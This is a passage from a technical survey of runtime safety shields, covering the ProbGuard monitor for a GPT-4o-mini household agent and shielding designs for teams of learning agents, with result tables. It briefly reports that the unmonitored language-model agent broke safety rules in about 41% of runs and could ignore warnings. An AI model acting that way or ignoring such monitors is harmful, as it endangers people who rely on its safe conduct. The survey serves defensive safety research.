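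### Thresholds for language-model agents

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), first released as Pro2Guard, applies a safety threshold to language models that carry out tasks step by step. These agents have no grid of positions, but a designer can describe their situation with a few yes-or-no facts instead. In the paper's main example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The relevant facts are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed.

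The program translates logs of earlier runs into these facts and estimates the probability of each change by counting, much as Jansen and colleagues did for ghosts. The result is a Markov chain, which is like an MDP without a choice of actions. During a run, the program looks up the probability of staying safe from the current state and intervenes if that probability is below a threshold.

This probability assumes that the agent will keep behaving as it usually does, whereas a standard shield assumes the safest possible behaviour from the next step on. The estimate therefore includes the risk from the agent's own later unsafe actions, and it goes out of date when the agent changes, for example after an update to the language model.

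Wang and Wei tested an agent on simulated household tasks. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They built each chain from 30 runs. The program either stopped the agent or added a warning to its instructions and let it continue.

| Intervention | Safety threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
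| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at a threshold of 0.9 prevented most unsafe runs, but it also reduced the number of completed tasks by more than four fifths. Warning it instead cut unsafe runs by about two thirds and preserved most of its usefulness, but the agent is free to ignore a warning.

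They also tested the program on Apollo, a self-driving system that contains no language model. It gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms in safe runs, but the shortest warning came only 0.01 seconds before the violation. The false-alarm rate was 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. Avoiding false alarms therefore meant giving no warning until a violation was more likely than not, at a threshold far below the 0.9999 in the left-turn study.

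More data would help, but a lot would be needed. Wang and Wei calculate that 185 to 1,016 runs would be enough to estimate the probability of a violation to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. An estimate with that margin of error still can't distinguish a 1% risk from a 10% risk. The calculation also assumes that the next state depends only on the current facts, whereas a language model's output depends on everything in its transcript.

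The household test involved one agent and no other participants. A model that describes a scene with yes-or-no facts stays small only when there are few facts, because each additional fact can double the number of states. Five facts give up to 32 states, and five more about a second participant raise the maximum to 1,024. With ten participants described this way, the maximum is 2<sup>50</sup>, or about 10<sup>15</sup>.

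## Experiments that shield several learning agents at once

Most of the designs so far shield one agent and use a fixed model of how everyone else moves. In a team of warehouse robots or automated cars, every agent may be learning. A teammate's policy changes during training, so probabilities estimated from its past behaviour soon go out of date. An action's safety can also depend on what the others choose at the same moment. However, a designer who controls the whole team can also restrict what the teammates do, which is not possible with pedestrians.

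### Why purely individual rules forbid too much

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a very small example in which two agents each choose action 0 or 1 at the same time. The only unsafe combination of choices, or joint action, is (1, 1). We can picture the agents as two robots at opposite ends of a narrow corridor, where 1 means entering and 0 means waiting.

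| | Robot 2 waits (0) | Robot 2 enters (1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 waits (0)** | Safe | Safe |
| **Robot 1 enters (1)** | Safe, and best for the team | Unsafe |

A central shield receives both robots' choices, so it can allow all three safe combinations. An individual shield receives only its own robot's choice. If it allows only actions that are safe whatever the other robot does, it forbids entering. Both robots then wait forever, and the team can't use its best option, (1, 0).

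Individual shields give each agent a set of allowed actions, and each agent chooses from its own set independently, so the allowed joint actions always form a complete rectangle in the table. The three safe cells don't form a rectangle, and the largest rectangles that fit within them are the left column, where robot 2 must wait, and the top row, where robot 1 must wait. Either is better than making both robots wait forever, but someone must decide beforehand which robot gives way. Larger teams lose more of their safe joint actions. If ten robots share the corridor and at most one may enter, there are 11 safe joint actions, and individual shields can allow only two of them at a time.

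Nearly all the designs below use an all-or-nothing test with no probability limit. One practical advantage is that the shield only has to account for what the teammates can do, without predicting their changing policies.

### One shield for the whole team, or one per region

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* begins with a central shield that receives every agent's chosen action. If the combination is unsafe, the shield replaces it with a safe one, changing as few agents' actions as possible, and penalises the agents it corrected. For example, if two agents are side by side in a row of squares and one tries to move towards the other, which is staying put, the shield keeps the moving agent where it is. The shield's model in this example is small because it records only the distance between the agents.

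Central shields were still infeasible for more than two agents on the grid maps, so the researchers also built factored shields, each covering one block of 3 × 3 squares. An agent can cross from one block to another only if the first block's shield allows it to leave and the second's allows it to enter. Otherwise, the agent stays where it is.

The experiments tested both designs with two agents on four maps. Each table cell gives the average number of collisions in the evaluation after training, then the average number of steps to reach the targets.

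| Map | No shield | Central shield | Factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.4, 8.7 | 0, 7.0 | 0, 7.3 |
| Pentagon | 0.2, 11.0 | 0, 12.1 | 0, 13.2 |
| MIT | 0.9, 42.9 | 0, 28.4 | 0, 30.0 |
| SUNY | 0.3, 14.0 | 0, 12.0 | 0, 14.0 |

The paper describes the policies learned with central and factored shields as similar in quality. The step counts support this, but on the MIT map the average reward was 73.9 with the central shield and 38.0 with factored shields.

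Factored shields also worked with four agents in an open area, where no central shield was feasible. In one scenario, the unshielded agents collided about 14,400 times over 20,000 training episodes and the shielded agents never did, but the unshielded agents earned more reward.

Factored shields need a default action that is always safe, here staying put. A vehicle that can't stop at once may not have one. The researchers also drew the regions by hand. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, add that the method saves little computation unless very few agents ever interact, since a shield for a crowded region has to account for all the agents in it together.

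### Shields that merge when agents meet

Dynamic shielding, which Xiao, Lyu and Dolan proposed in 2023, replaces the fixed regions with groups that change as the agents move. An agent's shield merges with those of nearby agents, and the shields split again when the agents separate. This reduces communication, because distant agents don't have to coordinate.

According to Brorholt and colleagues, these shields look only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they don't guarantee lasting safety. Merging also doesn't help much when many agents meet. For example, ten robots that meet at a warehouse exit would form a single group, whose shield would need a joint model of all ten.

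### Individual shields without communication

Melcer (2025), in *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments*, argues that even agents that can normally communicate need a safe backup for when hardware fails or radio interference cuts them off. A method by Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), provides shields of this kind. It computes a central shield beforehand and then splits it into individual ones:

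1. For each state, the program picks one safe joint action.
2. It then tries to add further actions, one agent and one action at a time.
3. It keeps an addition only if every joint action this creates is safe, and if each agent could still work out the shield's next state from its own observations.

In the corridor, the program might start with both robots waiting. Letting robot 1 enter adds only (1, 0), which is safe, so the program keeps it. Letting robot 2 enter as well would add (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the program rejects it, and robot 1 has right of way. Melcer compares this to a stop sign, where drivers can proceed without talking because they all know who goes first. But the program sets the priorities without considering reward. If it had tried robot 2 first, it would have ruled out the team's best option.

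The condition about the next state matters when agents can't see one another's actions. Suppose several agents each control a valve and water flows only some of the time. An agent that sees no flow can't tell whether a teammate's valve is closed, so a shield whose next state depends on that valve would be unable to determine its current state.

Melcer and colleagues tested two agents on the same four maps. The central shield allowed an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions, and the individual shields allowed 22.07. That is only about 5% fewer, but the extra restrictions apply when the agents are close together, which is when coordination matters most.

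None of the shielded agents collided. The table shows the average reward with random starting positions.

| Map | Central shield | Individual shields | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 78.6 | 76.1 | 83.6 |
| MIT | 82.6 | 83.2 | 81.4 |
| Pentagon | 88.4 | 80.3 | 89.1 |
| SUNY | 78.1 | 73.1 | 77.3 |

Melcer and colleagues conclude that neither individual shields nor a central shield is consistently better. But the gaps on the Pentagon and SUNY maps are more than twice their standard errors, so giving up communication probably reduced reward there. Individual shields did better in another test, where two particles with momentum could see each other's relative position but not speed. With random starts, the particles earned 80.5 with individual shields and 70.8 with a central shield. Without a shield, they earned 33.2 and committed about 116 violations in 100 episodes.

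The method still has to compute a central shield first, so it scales no better than a central shield as the number of agents grows. The model also has to be correct. Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions of their model that contained subtle but serious bugs, although the task involved only two agents on a grid.

### Partial views and missing models

Individual shields are harder to build when agents see different parts of the scene. Suppose agent 1 can't tell whether the world is in state A or C. In state A, agent 2 would consider A and B possible, so it would have to allow for what agent 1 would do in B. Agent 1 therefore has to consider what it would do in B, even though it knows the world isn't in B. This reasoning about each other's beliefs has no natural end.

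Melcer describes a 2024 method that avoids it. The designer writes one large logical formula requiring that each agent have at least one allowed action for every observation, and that no combination of allowed actions be unsafe. A SAT solver, which finds values that make a formula true, then searches for the action sets of all agents at once. If it finds none, the designer can add a memory of a few past observations to the shields, but the computing time can grow exponentially with the length of this memory. Some environments have no such shield at all.

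A further variant needs neither a model nor a written safety rule. In Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a neural network gives each action a<sub>i</sub> of agent i a safety score F<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1, and the agent may take any action that scores above 0.5. The network scales the scores so that each agent's best action always gets 1. During training, it combines them into a score for the joint action:

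F(s, a) = max(D(s, a), min<sub>i</sub> F<sub>i</sub>(s, a<sub>i</sub>))

Training pushes F towards 1 for safe joint actions and towards 0 for unsafe ones. In the corridor, F(1, 1) can be near 0 only if at least one robot's score for entering is near 0. Suppose robot 2's score is the low one. The joint action (0, 1) is safe, so its F should be 1, but robot 2's low score pulls the minimum down. The correction D makes up the difference. Without it, training would keep pushing robot 2's score back up. The agents don't use D when they act, so they don't need to communicate.

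In tests with two agents, on a grid map and in the cooking game Overcooked, unsafe actions fell to zero during training. In Overcooked, the shielded agents earned almost as much reward as unshielded ones, while agents trained with a large collision penalty learned nothing useful. However, the network can prevent collisions only after training on examples of them, and nothing guarantees that it has learned every case. The method also requires that the agents observe the full state and that every state have at least one safe joint action, but a moving vehicle may already be in a state that has none.

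### Obligations in a fixed order

The 2024 method by Brorholt and colleagues relies on obligations, where an obligation is a rule that one agent's shield enforces and that other agents' shields may assume is followed. The method doesn't need a central shield, even as a starting point.

The main test has ten cars driving in a line. A random process controls the front car, and nine learning agents control the others. Once a second, each agent chooses to brake, coast or accelerate. It observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Every gap has to stay above 0 and below 200 metres.

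No shield can protect the gap in front of its car using only these observations if there is another car behind. The car behind might hit the shielded car and bring it to a standstill, leaving it unable to control the gap ahead. This is much like the earlier example of a car caught between a pedestrian and a lorry.

The solution is to start at the back. No car is behind the last one, so its shield can guarantee the gap in front of it without assuming anything. The next car's shield can then assume that nothing will hit it from behind, and so on up the line. Each guarantee relies only on earlier ones, so the argument isn't circular. This approach would not have helped in the lorry example, because a lorry with failed brakes can't guarantee the gap in front of it.

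Individual shields took much less time to compute than a central one. Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a central shield for three cars after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they lowered the maximum gap to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the individual ones took 3 seconds. For the full range of gaps, one individual shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine agents could use copies of it.

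The agents also learned one at a time, each after the agents that affect it. Each run's score was the sum of the gaps, so lower is better. The shielded cars had no violations in the evaluation and scored 26,435. The best unshielded policy, trained with MAPPO, a standard method for teams, scored 16,854, but its cars followed each other very closely and risked crashing. Most MAPPO policies did far worse because of the penalty for unsafe states.

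In a second test, ten units of a chemical plant passed liquid to one another. The shields had to keep every unit within its storage capacity and keep the two that supplied consumers from running dry. The order ran from the first units to the last, since a unit's supply is guaranteed only if the units before it don't run out. Computing the shields took less than a second. The shielded agents reached a cost of 172, compared with 291 for the best MAPPO policy, so shielding didn't worsen performance in this case.

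These are the largest teams in the tests described here, but most agents in them interact with only a few neighbours. The designer also has to choose suitable obligations and order them, which Brorholt and colleagues call an art. In some tasks, no order works. For example, if two robots carry a heavy table up a slope and neither can hold it alone, each robot's obligation to keep hold depends on the other's.

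### Obligations that depend on one another

Adalat and colleagues allow this kind of mutual dependence. Their contracts contain one obligation for each agent, and a program checks the whole contract at once. It first checks that the obligations together imply the team's safety rule. Then it lists every state of the world, along with the status of each obligation, and removes those in which an agent has already broken its obligation. For each remaining state, it looks for a set of actions for each agent such that every combination of the agents' choices leads only to remaining states. It removes any state where no such sets exist, and repeats this step until nothing changes. The contract passes if the starting state is still on the list.

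The table-carrying contract would pass, because when both agents hold on, they reach another state in which both can hold on. A contract that passes is safe because the team starts in a state on the list and every allowed combination of actions leads to another, so no agent ever breaks its obligation.

The program keeps a library of the contracts that pass. During training, the team tries them in turn and then favours those that have recently earned the most reward, with a bonus for contracts it has rarely tried. It switches only between episodes, so every episode runs under a single approved contract. This solves the problem of right of way. For the corridor, the library could contain one contract in which robot 1 waits and another in which robot 2 waits, and the team would choose between them based on reward.

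Adalat and colleagues proved that the team can match the best safe policy if the library contains a contract that allows that policy. This condition is demanding. A contract that allows only the best action in every state would meet it, but the designer would already have to know the best action in every state to write that contract.

They tested 15 algorithm variants on six tasks, with three runs of a million steps for each setting.

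| Task | Learning agents | Contracts checked | Contracts approved | Would ordinary individual shields work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure plates | 3 | 2 | 1 | No |
| Warehouse | 2 | 1,369 | 16 | No |
| Connecting routes | 2 | 4,097 | 81 | No |
| Trains on a single track | 2 | 4,097 | 337 | Yes |
| Joint foraging | 2 | 4,097 | 390 | Yes |
| Car platoon | 2 | 12,001 | 22 | Yes |

In the pressure-plate task, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through to the goal. The safety rule requires that the runner always have a way back until it arrives. An ordinary individual shield has to allow for a holder stepping off, so it never lets the runner through the doors. A contract obliges each holder to stay on its plate until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner can cross safely.

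In the tasks where ordinary individual shields work, agents using contracts earned more reward than agents using those shields, and came close to a centrally controlled team with a central shield. The tests are weaker evidence about choosing from a large library, because at most two approved contracts in each task had obligations stricter than the safety rule, and in the warehouse none did.

They also don't show that the method can handle large teams. Brorholt and colleagues check each agent in a small model of what it can observe, whereas Adalat and colleagues check a contract against the state of the whole environment combined with the status of every obligation. Their check therefore needs a joint model, which grows exponentially, although the shields act individually once the check is complete.

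### Logic shields in games

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chatterji and Acar (2024) gave each agent its own logic shield, which reweights actions by their safety probabilities instead of blocking them. They use "safe" for any behaviour the designer wants, including cooperation, so most of their results are about steering agents rather than preventing accidents.

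In one game, two agents move around a grid and can either harvest plants alone or hunt a stag together for a larger reward. Hunting a stag alone brings a penalty. The weak shield encourages cooperation only when both agents are near a stag, and the strong shield encourages it everywhere.

| Shield | Stags per episode | Penalties per episode | Reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 5.5 | 13.7 |
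| Weak | 12.8 | 14.3 | 68.5 |
| Strong | 77.3 | 11.1 | 386.9 |

The improvement is large, but the strong shield also tells the agents most of the solution.

Chatterji and Acar also shielded only some of the agents. In their public goods game, each of five agents either keeps a coin or invests it. The game multiplies the invested coins by a factor and divides the result equally among all five. With a factor of 2.5, k investors end up with 0.5k coins each, and everyone else has 0.5k + 1. If a single shielded agent always invests and the others keep their coins, it ends up with 0.5 coins while they have 1.5 each. If all five are shielded and invest, each ends up with 2.5.

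In the tests, average reward rose with the number of shielded agents when the factor was in this middle range. With a factor of 0.5, investing wastes money, and average reward fell as more agents had shields. Some of the rise in cooperation was automatic, because shielded agents in this test always invested. But unshielded agents also cooperated more when they shared a neural network with shielded ones, since training the shielded agents changed the shared network. The five-agent stag hunt showed a similar effect. The effect on unshielded agents wouldn't carry over to traffic in which each company trains its own cars.

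The guarantee is weaker than in the other designs. Chatterji and Acar proved that each shielded policy is at least as safe on average as the original, as measured by that agent's own shield, but not that it is safe at every step. Suppose that each robot in the corridor example enters half the time, and each shield expects the other robot to do the same. The safety probability is then 0.5 for entering and 1 for waiting, so each shield lowers the chance of entering from one half to one third. The chance of a collision falls from 25% to 11%, whereas a simple right-of-way rule would reduce it to zero.

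### Local shields for agents that see only their surroundings

*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, April 2026) describes shields for agents that can't communicate and see only nearby squares. The designer specifies which states of the whole scene are safe to enter next, and a program turns this into a shield for each agent. Each shield tracks every situation consistent with what its agent has seen and allows only actions that are safe in all of them.

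This memory can make up for much of what the agents can't see. In one example, two blind agents have to reach their targets without colliding. Their observations never change, so a shield without memory can't help them. But if the designer specifies a safe sequence of three moves, each shield can enforce it just by counting steps.

The main test used agents that chose randomly among their allowed actions. The table shows results for the less restrictive of two shields on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles.

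| Agents | View | Collisions without a shield | Collisions with a shield | Shield failures | All targets reached with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 squares | 72.7% | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | None | 72.7% | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | 2 squares | 96.9% | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 1 square | 96.9% | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |

A shield fails when it has no action left that it can guarantee to be safe. So even with zero collisions recorded, not every run would necessarily have ended safely. With three agents that could see one square, the shield failed in 41.4% of runs. A stricter shield never failed, but it mostly kept the agents in place, and they reached all the targets in at most 5.5% of its runs on this grid.

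### What each design costs

The designs divide the burden differently between communication, computation and the designer's own knowledge.

| Design | Most learning agents tested | Communication while acting | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central shield | 2 | With the shield | Joint model |
| Factored shields | 4 | With the shields of nearby regions | Models of regions, a safe default action |
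| Individual shields split from a central one | 2 | None | Joint model |
| Learned shields | 2 | None | Feedback on each violation |
| Ordered obligations | 10 | None | Local models, obligations and their order |
| Contracts | 3 | None | Joint model, building blocks for obligations |
| Logic shields | 5 | None | Logical rules, safety information |
| Local shields for partial views | 3 | None | Joint model, description of safe behaviour |

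Designs that avoid communication depend on cooperation. If one driver in the platoon switches off the shield, the car ahead can no longer rely on the assumption behind its safety guarantee. A company can enforce cooperation in its own warehouse, but cars from different manufacturers would need a common standard. ACAS X has the same weakness, since an unequipped aircraft can't coordinate with the others.

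The effect of shielding on reward varied too much for a general rule. Shields reduced reward only slightly on most of the small maps and lowered the cost of running the chemical plant, but the shielded platoon had to keep larger gaps than the best unshielded cars. Ordered obligations look like the best choice for a large team with a clear chain of dependence. Contracts suit small teams that need to coordinate closely, as long as a joint model is feasible.

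### Probability limits for a team

All-or-nothing guarantees are of little use when some risk is unavoidable. In principle, a central shield can enforce a probability limit for a team by treating the team as one agent that chooses joint actions. The proofs for limits over a whole run then apply, but the joint model requires more computation and the agents have to communicate.

Among work on individual shields, Yang and Yoshida come closest to a probabilistic shield. They use the program PRISM to calculate the lowest and highest probability of an unsafe state, and of a shield failure, over all the policies the agents might follow. In the example with the blind agents, all of these probabilities were zero. The calculation measures the risk but doesn't keep it below a limit. Yang and Yoshida leave probabilistic versions of their shields to future work, as do Adalat and colleagues.

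Obligations that each have a small chance of failure could be combined by adding those chances. Suppose each of nine cars has at most a 0.1% chance of breaking its obligation over a whole trip, as long as the others keep theirs. If any obligation is broken, some car must be the first to break one, alone or together with others. Every car's assumptions hold until then, so each car has at most a 0.1% chance of being among the first. The chance that any car breaks its obligation is therefore at most 0.9%.

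The 0.1% would have to hold for the most dangerous behaviour that the other cars' obligations allow, because their policies are still changing. Each car would also need a shield that enforces a limit over the whole trip, for example with a risk budget. Fixed shares would waste some of the team's allowance, because a car on an empty road couldn't pass its unused share to one in heavy traffic without communicating.
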